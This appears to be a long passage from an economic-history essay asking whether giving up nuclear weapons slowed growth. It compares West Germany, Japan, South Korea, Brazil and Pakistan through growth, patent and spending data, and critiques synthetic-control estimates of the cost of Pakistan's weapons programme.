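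The years after 1970 allow a fairer comparison, because Britain, France and West Germany had by then reached similar incomes. Britain, France and the whole of Germany were within 6 per cent of one another in 1970, and West Germany by itself was only slightly richer. Over the next twenty years Britain grew by 2.1 per cent a year, France by 2.2 and West Germany by about 2.2, so the earlier gap in growth rates had almost disappeared. West Germany went without nuclear weapons throughout this period and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the middle of it.

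This is decent evidence against a large economic penalty, but not against one of a few per cent. Neither Italy nor Canada had nuclear weapons, yet Italy grew about 0.35 percentage points a year faster over the same period, enough to change their relative incomes by about 7 per cent. The line for the earlier period was even less precise, typically missing a country's growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which adds up to about an eighth of income after two decades.

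Catch-up growth is also not automatic. South Korea, India and Pakistan all had incomes of about $1,000 per person in 1950. By 1970 South Korea's was about twice as high as either of the others', and by 1990 it was more than five times Pakistan's and more than six times India's. South Korea had pulled ahead before India tested a nuclear device or Pakistan began a weapons programme. Forgoing the bomb did not guarantee success either. The Philippines, an American ally that joined the treaty in 1972, started out richer than South Korea, but its income per person was only $3,502 in 1990, compared with $15,841 in Taiwan, which exported manufactured goods as South Korea did.

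A government's plan for growth may have influenced its nuclear policy. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work the National Security Archive mentions, thinks domestic politics, especially leaders' efforts to stay in power, may explain nuclear decisions better than international constraints do. In Solingen's account, leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment have reason to avoid a weapons programme because it could deter investors and bring sanctions, which would do less harm to leaders who rely on protected domestic industries.

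If this is right, export-minded governments tended both to grow quickly and to give up the bomb, and a simple comparison of growth rates would understate the economic harm of giving it up. South Korea fits the theory imperfectly, since Park Chung Hee pursued exports and a bomb at the same time. But its dependence on trade made the bomb harder to keep pursuing. Lanoszka argues that the most useful way for the United States to put pressure on an ally with nuclear ambitions is through that ally's need for American goods and technology. If South Korea had insisted on the bomb, it might therefore have grown more slowly.

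### West Germany

West Germany grew fastest in the 1950s, well before Willy Brandt's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. German income per person, counting east and west together, rose by 7.1 per cent a year in the 1950s and by 3.5 per cent a year in the 1960s.

In June 1948 the Western occupation authorities replaced the old currency, which had lost most of its value, and Ludwig Erhard, then the economic director of the western zones, lifted many price controls. Goods that shopkeepers had been hoarding reappeared within days. American aid under the Marshall Plan paid for imports that West Germany could not otherwise afford, although the aid was small compared with the country's own investment.

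The country also had an unusually large supply of skilled labour. About eight million Germans expelled from Eastern Europe had settled there by 1950, and about three million more people came from East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Firms trained young workers through apprenticeships that combined paid work with school. Unions accepted moderate wage increases in the 1950s, which left companies with profits to invest.

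West Germany's exports nearly doubled as a share of output during the 1950s. The rest of Europe was rebuilding and needed the machinery, vehicles and chemicals in which German firms had specialised before the war. After the European Economic Community was created in 1958, those firms had easier access to French, Italian and Benelux customers. This growth depended on neighbours being willing to trade with a country they had recently fought, but not on having a nuclear arsenal. West Germany's 1954 renunciation of nuclear weapons was part of the settlement that brought it into the Western alliance.

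West Germany's growth slowed as reconstruction finished and the flow of refugees stopped. Firms recruited workers from Italy, Turkey and elsewhere, but wages rose faster than before. The country had its first post-war recession in 1966–67. In the 1970s a stronger currency made exports more expensive and the oil crisis raised energy prices, as it did in France and Britain. After reunification, the western states had to pay for new infrastructure and large social benefits in the east, where much of industry could not compete.

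### Japan

Comparing a country's growth before and after it joined the treaty is a poor way to measure the treaty's effect. Japan's income per person grew by 9.3 per cent a year in the 1960s but only 3.3 per cent a year in the 1970s, the decade when it joined. If the treaty caused that slowdown, it reduced Japan's annual growth by 6 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the treaty helped South Korea, where growth rose from 7.4 per cent a year in the 1970s to 8.6 per cent in the 1980s.

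Japan had more room to catch up than West Germany did. Its income in 1950 was about a fifth of the American level and more than a third below its wartime peak. The Western European line predicts growth of about 5.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970 for a country that poor, but Japan grew by 8.4 per cent.

Investment was one reason for Japan's growth. Japanese households saved a great deal, and banks lent the money to industry. By the late 1960s the country was putting more than a third of its output into factories, equipment, housing and infrastructure. American military orders during the Korean War had given its manufacturers an early boost, and joining GATT, an international trade agreement, in 1955 opened more foreign markets. Japan had also had near-universal primary schooling since before the First World War, so new factories could hire workers who could read instructions.

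Japanese companies bought much of their technology, signing thousands of licences with foreign firms in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1953 a small Tokyo company that later became Sony agreed to pay $25,000 for a licence to make transistors, which it used in portable radios. AT&T's Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, and the US armed forces helped to pay for its development and were among its largest early buyers. West German politicians expected to miss out on this kind of spin-off, but Sony obtained it through a licence even though Japan had no nuclear weapons.

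The Ministry of International Trade and Industry had to approve the foreign currency for Sony's payment and took months to do so. Economists have long disputed its wider influence. The ministry controlled access to foreign currency and technology, and it steered cheap loans to chosen industries such as steel. Admirers credit it with coordinating investment that private firms would have thought too risky. Sceptics reply that some of the industries it helped most, including coal mining and textiles, were in decline, and that Sony and Honda succeeded with little encouragement. The ministry probably mattered less than the high rate of investment and the supply of technology from abroad.

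Japan imported almost all its oil, so the oil crisis of 1973 ended the boom, and output fell in 1974. Growth would have slowed anyway, because by 1970 Japan's income was close to Britain's and it had fewer foreign methods left to copy. Japan still grew faster than any other rich country in the table during the next two decades.

Japan's growth almost stopped after share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Banks were left with loans that borrowers could not repay, and often propped up failing companies instead of admitting the losses. The number of people of working age began to fall in the mid-1990s, which holds down output per person even if each worker produces more. Since 2000, Japan's growth per person of working age has been much closer to that of other rich countries. Italy, which has also aged quickly, grew at the same rate as Japan between 1990 and 2020.

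### South Korea

When the Korean War ended in 1953, South Korea was one of the poorest countries in the world and depended on American aid for most of its imports. Its total output grew by 4.0 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED series *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*. The population was growing by almost 3 per cent a year, so output per person grew by only about 1 per cent a year.

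South Korea nevertheless had some of the foundations for later growth. A land reform around 1950 had broken up large estates, and by the early 1960s nearly all children attended primary school. Park, who took power in a military coup in 1961, used the state's control of the banks to push companies into exporting. Companies could borrow at well below the market interest rate if they met their export targets, and could lose these loans if they didn't. Exports rose from about $100 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977.

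South Korea's first exports were wigs, clothing and plywood, made with cheap labour. In 1973 Park's government began a drive to build up steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and chemicals. Park also wanted the drive to produce factories that could make weapons, because the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops in 1971. The covert nuclear programme began in the same period and for a related reason.

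South Korea gave up pursuing nuclear weapons but went on developing a conventional arms industry, alongside factories that made ships and cars. If military production has useful by-products, South Korea had some of them without the bomb. The heavy-industry drive created too much capacity and a lot of debt. It contributed to a recession in 1980, along with another rise in oil prices and the turmoil after Park's assassination. But the favoured industries grew quickly afterwards and later supplied most of the country's exports.

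South Korea's income per person rose by 8.6 per cent a year in the 1980s, after the government had ended its nuclear weapons programme. Families invested heavily in secondary and university education, and large companies began doing their own research instead of relying on Japanese and American designs. Foreign markets, above all the American one, remained open to South Korean exports.

The 1997 Asian financial crisis interrupted this growth. South Korean banks and companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currencies, often for short periods, and could not repay when lenders lost confidence. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) organised a rescue of more than $55 billion, and output fell by about 5 per cent in 1998. The economy recovered quickly, but growth in income per person slowed from 5.2 per cent a year in the 1990s to 3.2 per cent in the 2000s and 2.0 per cent in the 2010s. South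 Korea had become a rich country with an ageing population, and by 2020 its income per person was higher than Japan's, France's or Britain's in this dataset.

### Patents and research spending

National income can grow for a long time on borrowed technology, so it is only indirect evidence about the "technological gap" that worried Brandt. Patents are more direct evidence. The rounded figures below count patents that the United States granted to residents of other countries, which means the same rules applied to all of these inventors, but the comparison leaves out the United States itself.

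| Country | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,600 | 19,500 | 52,000 |
| Germany (West Germany in 1970) | 4,400 | 7,600 | 17,000 |
| South Korea | Under 10 | 200 | 22,000 |
| France | 1,700 | 2,900 | 7,000 |
| Britain | 3,000 | 2,800 | 7,000 |
| Brazil | Under 50 | 40 | 400 |

In 1990 Germans received more American patents than the British and French combined. Japan received about three times as many per person as either Britain or France. Part of the difference comes from the mix of industries, because electronics firms file many patents on small improvements while a pharmaceutical company may depend on a few. West Germany was also well ahead of France in 1970, so its lead does not show that joining the treaty helped. But if joining had been a serious handicap, the lead should have narrowed, and the gap in absolute numbers widened instead.

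In the late 1980s Japan and West Germany also spent considerably more of their income on non-defence research than the United States did. Each of the three countries spent somewhat under 3 per cent of GDP on research and development, but defence took about a third of the American total and very little of the other two. South Korea now spends about 5 per cent of GDP on research, including defence research, compared with about 3.4 per cent in the United States and Japan, 3.1 per cent in Germany and 2.2 per cent in France.

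The bomb was only one part of American defence research, and probably not the part with the most valuable by-products. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon funded, and American firms kept a long lead in software and microprocessors. Japan and West Germany may have missed something by doing so little military research, but the treaty left them free to do as much conventional military research as they wanted. They could also buy or license many of the results of American work, and American military protection made it easier for them to spend their research money on civil projects.

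### Brazil's boom and debt crisis

Brazil remained outside the treaty for its first 28 years, so it offers a rough test of the claim that keeping the nuclear option was good for growth. For a while, its economic record seemed to support the diplomats who had warned in 1967 of permanent inferiority. Output grew by around 10 per cent a year between 1968 and 1973, which Brazilians called their economic miracle. Income per person rose by 5.9 per cent a year over the 1970s, compared with 3.7 per cent in Mexico, which had joined the treaty in 1969.

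But Brazil was growing quickly long before it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Brazil*, total output grew by 6.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1958. Tariffs protected domestic manufacturers, and the government built roads, power stations and steelworks. The military regime that took power in 1964 reduced inflation, encouraged exports and borrowed abroad to pay for more investment.

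After the oil price rise of 1973, Brazil borrowed to keep its economy growing. It imported about four-fifths of its oil, and its government took out foreign loans for dams, steel plants and the West German reactors. Many of these loans had variable interest rates, so Brazil's interest payments soared when the American central bank raised rates sharply from 1979 to bring down inflation. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its debts, foreign banks stopped lending to most of Latin America. Brazil owed close to $100 billion by the middle of the decade and suspended interest payments to foreign banks in 1987. Prices rose more than tenfold in 1990.

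Brazil's income per person was 5 per cent lower in 1990 than in 1980. South Korea had also borrowed heavily, but it exported a much larger share of its output and could earn the foreign currency to service its debts. Its workforce was also better educated, with the average adult having more than seven years of schooling in 1980, compared with about three in Brazil.

### The covert programme

Brazil's covert nuclear programme overlapped with only the last part of the boom. It began around 1979, after the United States had tried to stop the West German deal and the jet nozzle had started to look like a poor way to enrich uranium. Its organisers called it the parallel programme, because it ran alongside the civil one but outside international safeguards.

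Each of Brazil's armed services had its own project. The navy developed centrifuges to enrich fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine. The air force worked on enriching uranium with lasers, and the army planned a reactor that could have produced plutonium. In 1986 a newspaper revealed that the air force had drilled a shaft about 300 metres deep at a base in the Cachimbo hills in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. The following year President José Sarney announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether any Brazilian government decided to build a bomb or the services only wanted the ability to build one.

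The programme can't have caused much of the debt crisis. Even at a high estimate of $3 billion over ten years, it would have cost about 0.1 per cent of Brazil's GDP, which averaged roughly $260 billion a year in the 1980s. The civil reactors cost more and added to the foreign debt, but they accounted for only a small part of it.

Foreign debt, inflation and dependence on commodity prices explain the differences between Latin American economies in the 1980s much better than nuclear policy does. Income per person fell by about 6 per cent across the region during the decade, slightly more than in Brazil. It fell by 2 per cent in Mexico, 22 per cent in Argentina and 29 per cent in Peru. Argentina, like Brazil, had built an enrichment plant outside safeguards, but Mexico and Peru were members of the treaty and had no such programmes.

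### From the 1991 agreement to the treaty

Brazil gave up the nuclear option in stages, and an agreement with Argentina mattered more than the treaty. The two countries were longtime rivals and suspected each other's nuclear work. In November 1985, soon after both had returned to civilian rule, Sarney and the Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín, began nuclear cooperation, and each later visited the other's previously secret enrichment plants. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, marked the closure of the shaft at Cachimbo by throwing a shovelful of lime into it.

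In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and not to make nuclear explosives of any kind, including the peaceful ones that Brazil had refused to give up in 1967. The agreement created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement that December added inspections by the IAEA.

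This arrangement removed Brazil's strongest security reason for wanting a bomb without requiring it to join the treaty it had called discriminatory, and let Brazil keep the navy's centrifuges. Brazil also had economic motives. It was creating a common market with Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay, and it wanted foreign investment and easier access to the nuclear, space and computing technology that exporters had been restricting. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995, and Brazil followed in September 1998 under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso. By then Brazil had already accepted the treaty's main obligations through other agreements.

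Brazil has grown slowly for most of the time since then. In the Maddison figures, its income per person rose by 3.8 per cent a year in the 2000s, when China was buying large quantities of its iron ore and soybeans. The price adjustment in those figures inflates that rate. Income then fell slightly over the 2010s because of a severe recession in 2014–16 and the pandemic. Over the two decades together, Brazil grew by 1.7 per cent a year, faster than Mexico's 1.0 per cent and the Latin American average of 1.2 per cent.

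None of this is evidence for or against an economic penalty. Before the 1990s Brazil had kept the option of building a bomb but never had one, so we cannot tell from the debt crisis how an arsenal would have affected its economy. It later gave up the option, which had produced little of commercial value except centrifuges, and it kept those. There is also no obvious date from which to measure the effect, because Brazil gave up the option in stages over ten years, through the constitution, the agreement with Argentina and the treaty. The date of accession is a particularly bad choice because investors were pulling money out of Brazil in September 1998, after Russia's default the month before. The IMF arranged a $41.5 billion rescue in November, and the currency collapsed in January.

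## 1998 to 2026: estimates of what a weapons programme costs or returns

The growth and patent records make a very large penalty implausible, but they cannot rule out a small one. Researchers have tried to be more precise by adding up what governments spend on their arsenals or, in a few cases, by estimating how an economy would have grown without a weapons programme.

### The price of an arsenal

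For most of the Cold War, nobody in the American government knew the total cost of its nuclear weapons. In 1998 the Brookings Institution published an estimate in the book *Atomic Audit*. According to *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, by the book's editor, Schwartz, the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on them between 1940 and 1996, or 29 per cent of its military spending. That was roughly 2.5 per cent of the country's output over those 57 years, which was a little over $200 trillion in the same prices.

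Later costs for waste and dismantling bring the total to $5.8 trillion. Bombs and warheads account for 7 per cent of that. Aircraft, missiles, submarines and other delivery systems account for 56 per cent, defences against nuclear attack for 16 per cent, and communications and intelligence for 14 per cent. The total also includes a guess about the nuclear share of equipment with two uses, such as fighter aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs. The audit assigned 15 per cent of the cost of these general forces to the nuclear mission, or $1.2 trillion, about a fifth of the total.

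The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publishes yearly estimates of nuclear weapons spending by all nine nuclear-armed states. Its *Premeditated* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $118.8 billion, 19 per cent more than the year before. The last column below shows ICAN's figures divided by each country's approximate GDP.

| Country | Nuclear weapons spending, 2025 | Share of military spending | Share of GDP |
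|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion | 7% | 0.2% |
| China | $13.5 billion | 4% | 0.1% |
| Britain | $12.6 billion | 14% | 0.3% |
| Russia | $9.5 billion | 5% | 0.4% |
| France | $7.7 billion | 11% | 0.2% |
| India | $2.8 billion | 3% | 0.1% |
| Pakistan | $1.5 billion | 10% | 0.4% |
| Israel | $1.2 billion | 3% | 0.2% |
| North Korea | $0.7 billion | 6% | Unknown |

China publishes no reliable figures, so ICAN assumed that it spends 4 per cent of its military budget on nuclear weapons. Estimates also vary with what they include. For 2011 the disarmament group Global Zero put the core cost of the nine arsenals at $67 billion. Adding missile defence and damage to health and the environment, among other things, raised it to $105 billion, as Page and Thakur report in *Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

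Britain and France are the best guides to what West Germany or Japan might have paid, since they are about the same size and have mid-sized arsenals. Both now spend 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of GDP on their nuclear forces. Starting from nothing costs more, because a country must build fuel plants, missiles and submarines at about the same time. France spent roughly 1 per cent of its GDP on its nuclear forces in the late 1960s. Britain saved money by getting its submarine missiles from the United States.

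A government could recover some of what it spends on nuclear weapons if they let it keep a smaller army. American officials expected this in the 1950s, but Schwartz finds that the United States ended up with enormous nuclear and conventional arsenals. Page and Thakur say the same of nuclear-armed states in general, because these states cannot use their nuclear weapons in most conflicts. Pakistan was poor and had more reason than most to economise, but Butt's *Do Nuclear Weapons Affect the Guns-butter Trade-off* finds that it reinforced its conventional posture against India, mainly because it still wanted to change the status of Kashmir. Pakistan might have wanted an even larger army without the bomb, so the bomb may have saved it some money, but nobody can observe that saving and no government should count on one.

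### Pakistan compared with a synthetic control

Budgets leave out indirect effects such as sanctions, lost investment and the diversion of engineers from other work. Mayberry (2023), in *The Economic Cost of A Nuclear Weapon*, tried to estimate the combined cost of these effects for Pakistan, which started its weapons programme in 1972 and first tested a bomb in 1998.

Mayberry used synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries. A computer chooses the weights so that the average follows the country's income as closely as possible before the event. In Pakistan's case, if *Y* is income per person and *w* is the weight on each comparison country *j*, the basic version of the method chooses the weights that minimise

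*Σ (Y of Pakistan in year t − Σ wⱼ × Y of country j in year t)²*

over the years 1950 to 1972. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. The same weights then give an estimate of Pakistan's income after 1972 without the programme.

For example, a country's income might rise from 100 to 130 before the event. Over the same years, one comparison country goes from 80 to 100 and another from 120 to 160, so the average of the two matches the first country's income exactly. After the event, the comparison countries reach 120 and 200, so the synthetic income is their average, 160. If the real country reaches only 140, the estimated loss is 20, or 12.5 per cent of the synthetic income.

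Mayberry finds that Pakistan's GDP per person was 27.8 per cent lower on average between 1973 and 1997 than it would have been without its nuclear weapons programme, a loss of about $718 a year. These figures imply an actual income of about $1,865 per person and a synthetic income, the estimate for Pakistan without the programme, of about $2,580. Mayberry's dissertation, *The Political Economy of Demilitarization*, instead describes the economy as 27.8 per cent smaller than expected 25 years after the programme began.

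The two wordings imply very different effects on growth. If the gap opened steadily and averaged 27.8 per cent over 25 years, it would have reached about 50 per cent by the end, and Pakistan would have grown about 2.8 percentage points a year faster without the programme. In the Maddison figures its income per person grew by 2.6 per cent a year between 1970 and 1990, so it would have grown by more than 5 per cent, well ahead of China and Japan at the time. If the gap was 27.8 per cent only at the end, the programme slowed growth by about 1.3 points a year, and Pakistan would otherwise have grown about as fast as China.

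Both versions are hard to reconcile with how fast Pakistan's economy was already growing. Its total output grew by 4.7 per cent a year in the 1970s and 6.3 per cent a year in the 1980s, according to *Bangladesh And Pakistan*, from the Pakistani economic research institute PIDE. Husain, in *Seventy five years Pakistan economy*, counts the country among the fastest-growing developing economies from 1950 to 1990. A fast-growing economy can still fall short of its potential, but a shortfall this large needs an explanation.

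*The Price of Nonconventional Security* (Khan, 2016) estimates that Pakistan's nuclear programme cost about $1.1 billion in 2014–15, counting the budgets of the main nuclear institutions, nuclear-related imports and the pay of 120,000 staff. Khan calls this about 1 per cent of GDP, but Pakistan's GDP was then around $270 billion, so it was closer to 0.4 per cent. Estimates for earlier years vary widely. Khan cites a Pakistani official who put the cost of the nuclear and missile programmes at $3.2 billion over about three decades, and another writer who put it at $12 billion for 1978 to 1989 alone.

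Even the $12 billion estimate falls far short. It comes to $1 billion a year, or a little over 3 per cent of Pakistan's GDP at the time. GDP includes government spending on weapons, so this money reduces GDP only if it displaces something that would have made the economy grow. If every dollar had come out of investment that earned 15 per cent a year, annual growth would have been about half a percentage point lower, and output about 6 per cent lower after 12 years.

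Sanctions could account for more, but for much of the period Mayberry studied, Pakistan was receiving American aid while it built a bomb. The United States cut off aid over the nuclear programme in 1979, resumed it on a large scale in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990.

### What else changed in Pakistan around 1972

Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power that month and began the weapons programme within weeks. His government also nationalised much of Pakistani industry.

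*Pakistan's Search for a Successful Model of National Political Economy* describes the economic damage. East Pakistan's exports had kept the country's external balance positive, and it turned negative without them. Nationalisation derailed industrial development, and the government's deficit rose above 10 per cent of GDP. West Pakistani factories also lost a protected market. A column in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes a warning from The Economist that selling their goods elsewhere would require better quality, imported equipment and perhaps subsidies.

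*Bhutto's economic policies were disastrous for Pakistan*, an opinion piece in the Express Tribune, reports that inflation averaged 17.3 per cent a year from 1972 to 1977, compared with 11.6 per cent across Asia, and that Pakistan's share of world exports fell by a quarter between 1972 and 1976. Khan (2021), in *Macroeconomic Balances*, reports later shocks too. Pakistan's export prices fell relative to its import prices by nearly 2 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and the country took in about three million refugees.

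Synthetic control cannot separate these events from the weapons programme. *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that the method needs the event under study to be unrelated to shocks that hit only the country in question. It can account for a world recession because the comparison countries suffer it too, but none of them lost its eastern half in 1971, as Pakistan did. The problem is especially serious for Pakistan because the defeat was also a main reason for wanting the bomb, so the shock and the programme were very likely to occur together.

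Mayberry's robustness checks do not solve this problem. One of them assigns each comparison country a hypothetical weapons programme starting in 1972 and calculates its gap. If Pakistan's gap is unusually large, something unusual probably happened to Pakistan, but the test cannot show whether it was the weapons programme or the partition. Other checks drop individual countries or match on different characteristics, which improves the comparison but does not remove the effects of any of the events of 1971 and 1972. Using a different statistical method may not help much either, because Bove, Elia and Smith show that synthetic control and regressions on many countries produce closely related estimates of what conflict costs.

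*The Economic Costs of Civil War* (Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda, 2014) used synthetic control on 20 countries and estimated that civil war reduced GDP per person by an average of 17.5 per cent. If Mayberry's figure measured only the effect of the bomb, a secret programme that cost at most a few per cent of GDP would have done more damage than a typical civil war. The figure probably includes much of the damage from Pakistan's own civil war and from nationalisation.

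The oil crisis adds a less obvious problem. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, shows that two economies can follow the same path for years even though one depends much more on, for instance, the oil price. When the price later moves sharply, they separate, and the estimate is wrong by roughly

*(the country's exposure − the synthetic control's exposure) × the size of the shock*

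A close match beforehand does not show that the comparison will remain accurate. Mayberry's matching period ended in 1972, after two decades of cheap and stable oil, and the oil price roughly quadrupled over the next two years. Pakistan's earlier growth was almost no guide to how that increase would affect its economy. The error could go in either direction, since Pakistan paid more for oil but many Pakistanis found work in the Gulf and sent money home.

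The weapons programme probably cost Pakistan something, because the country was poor and short of engineers. But the 27.8 per cent figure is better read as an estimate of everything that went wrong in Pakistan after 1971 than as the cost of the programme.

### Iran and the cost of punishment

Estimates for other states are scarce. The closest comparison is Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but has paid heavily for a programme that other governments suspected was meant to produce them. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments.

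A standard synthetic control suggests that these sanctions reduced Iran's GDP per person by 12 per cent in 2012–15 and by 8 per cent afterwards. But world oil prices fell by more than half from 2014, and Iran depended on oil much more than its synthetic control did. When Spruk adjusts for this, the estimated loss in 2012–15 is still about 12 per cent, but the later loss disappears. We cannot tell from these data whether the sanctions did lasting harm.

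An earlier paper, *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (Spruk, February 2026), measured Iran's losses from 2006–07, when the country accelerated uranium enrichment and turned away from compromise. It found a shortfall that deepened over nearly two decades. The estimate covers the effects of the whole confrontation with the West, including those of frightened investors and weaker institutions, but it is open to the same objection because it relies on a long-run comparison for an oil exporter.

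The 12 per cent loss is nevertheless the most credible large estimate in this literature. It measures the effect of other governments' actions against Iran, not the effect of the money and scientists the programme used up. It therefore supports the suspicion that states without nuclear weapons did comparatively well partly because they avoided the punishment a weapons programme would have brought.

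### Whether military research pays

The evidence so far concerns costs, but the West Germans who worried about spin-off in 1967 thought a weapons programme would bring returns. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, provides some of the best evidence on such returns, using data on industries in rich countries and on French firms.

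A simple comparison would be misleading, because governments may give research money to industries that are already thriving. The researchers therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars and politics, to predict how much each industry would receive. When government-funded research rose by 10 per cent, firms spent about 5 per cent more of their own money on research, so public money added to private research instead of replacing it.

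Productivity also improved slightly. If defence research in an industry rose by 1 per cent of the industry's output, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would rise to less than 1.1 per cent. The United States spent about 1 per cent of GDP on defence research in the late 1980s. On this estimate, a country that did none would be at most 2 per cent behind in productivity after twenty years. A country that gave up only the nuclear part would fall behind by less. The study also found that defence research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad, so a country without the programme gets some of the benefit.

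Estimates of this kind can miss rare inventions that change the whole economy. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan argued that military research and purchasing were important to six such inventions: mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, the internet and satellites. He argued that without the military, several would have arrived much later and nuclear power might not have arrived at all.

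Ruttan compares what happened with a world in which no military paid for this research. But the United States would go on paying for it whether or not another country joined the treaty, so what mattered to West Germany or Japan was how much of the benefit stayed in America. In computing a good deal of it stayed, and American firms kept their lead for decades. Nuclear power is Ruttan's clearest case, but much less of its benefit stayed in America, because foreign firms could buy licences and improve the designs.

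William Weida, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued at the launch of the Brookings audit that nuclear spending creates less economic activity than other public spending and leaves behind little useful infrastructure. *The Economic Implications of Nuclear Weapons* (Weida, 1998) gives no estimate of the difference, but the point about infrastructure is persuasive, because a plutonium plant is of little use to a region after it closes and may be expensive to clean up.

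Research on the economic effects of military spending as a whole is divided. J. Paul Dunne and Nan Tian surveyed nearly 170 studies in 2013 and found more evidence that military spending harms growth than that it helps, especially in post-Cold War data. By contrast, Ethan Ilzetzki estimated in a 2025 report for the Kiel Institute that a temporary increase in Europe's military spending of 1 per cent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by about a quarter of a per cent, because firms learn from large orders and do more research.

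These findings may both be right, since a country can learn more by developing its own equipment than by importing tanks. *The Economics of War* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which military spending helps innovation up to a point and then harms it. The model uses a stronger innovation effect for the United States than for Iran, but these values are assumptions and were not measured.

### What Japan saved by spending 1 per cent of GDP on defence

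Japan's defence spending fell to about 1 per cent of GDP in the late 1960s, and in 1976 its government made that a formal ceiling. In the early 1980s West Germany spent about 3 per cent and Britain about 5. Many people have concluded that Japan grew rich because it did not have to pay for its own defence.

Suppose Japan would otherwise have spent 3 per cent. It then had an extra 2 per cent of GDP to use each year, which over twenty years adds up to 40 per cent of one year's output. The effect on growth depends on how much of this it invested:

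*extra growth = return on investment × extra investment as a share of GDP*

If Japan invested all of the saving at a return of 15 per cent, annual growth would be 0.3 percentage points higher, and income would be about 6 per cent higher after twenty years. If it invested a third and consumed the rest, income would be about 2 per cent higher. Both estimates are somewhat too high because they ignore wear and tear on the new equipment. Japan's income per person grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1970 and 1990, so the saving was useful but explains little of that growth.

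The size of the saving also depends on the choice of 3 per cent. Page and Thakur give a 2010 average of 1.7 per cent for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Compared with that average, Japan saved only 0.7 per cent of GDP a year.

Very little of this saving came from giving up nuclear weapons. The invented figures below show Japan's defence burden in four situations, assuming that an arsenal costs 0.5 per cent of GDP and does not reduce conventional spending.

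| | With the American umbrella | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Under the American nuclear umbrella, Japan saves 0.5 per cent of GDP by not building an arsenal. The umbrella saves it another 2 per cent, because without it Japan would need much larger conventional forces. If building a bomb would have ended American protection, Japan's realistic alternative was to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence, and the combined saving was 2.5 per cent. A country that gives up nuclear weapons without an ally to defend it, as Brazil did, can expect only the smaller saving.

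Even the 2 per cent probably overstates the umbrella's effect. South Korea had the same protector but spent around 5 per cent of GDP on defence in about 1980, because it faced a large hostile army across a land border. West Germany, also under the umbrella, spent three times Japan's share of GDP. Japan's pacifist constitution, its voters and the sea around it must therefore explain part of its low spending. Japan has since dropped its ceiling on defence spending, and in late 2025 the government brought forward its target of 2 per cent of GDP to the year ending in March 2026.

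Alliances may also help growth through trade. In a dissertation covering 140 years of trade, Mayberry finds that pairs of countries trade more when they are allies, and that the gains are larger when they also reduce their military capacity. Mayberry also finds that countries that demilitarised after 1960 had incomes 15 to 20 per cent higher after twenty years, a gain several times larger than the Japanese calculation suggests. However, governments tend to cut their forces when they feel safe, and peace helps growth whatever happens to the defence budget, so demilitarisation may not account for all of the difference.

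### Solingen and the direction of cause

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen compared nine cases, four in East Asia and five in the Middle East, and argued from them that leaders who depend on exports have reason to avoid a weapons programme. She thought theories based on security alone could not explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave up the bomb while other threatened states kept trying to get one.

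Besides frightening investors, a weapons programme strengthens the military and state enterprises that compete with exporters for money. But a nationalist leader may gain popularity by defying foreigners. Solingen treats this as a tendency rather than a law. She also thinks giving up an existing arsenal is harder than abandoning a programme early, so a country may keep its weapons after opening its economy.

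Some cases fit Solingen's argument badly. India tested weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy, though she could reply that it had exploded its first device long before the reforms. Park Chung Hee wanted both exports and a bomb, but he backed down when foreign suppliers threatened to withhold reactors, which is roughly what she would predict.

If Solingen is right, the distortion in growth comparisons could be large. Suppose an export strategy adds 2 percentage points a year to growth, giving up the bomb subtracts 0.3 points, and every government with an export strategy gives it up. The countries that renounced the bomb then grow 1.7 points faster than the others. An observer would conclude that renunciation had no effect on growth or even raised it, although it had reduced growth in every country that chose it.

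The same reasoning undermines the Pakistani estimate. Bhutto nationalised industry and started the weapons programme, which makes him a good example of Solingen's inward-looking leader. Some of the damage that Mayberry's method attributes to the bomb would then come from Bhutto's economic policy. The success of Japan and South Korea and the losses of Pakistan both make renunciation look better than it was because they include the effects of economic policy, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

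A better test would be a country that changed its nuclear policy but not its economic policy. Brazil and Argentina do not qualify, because in the early 1990s they were opening their economies as they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons.

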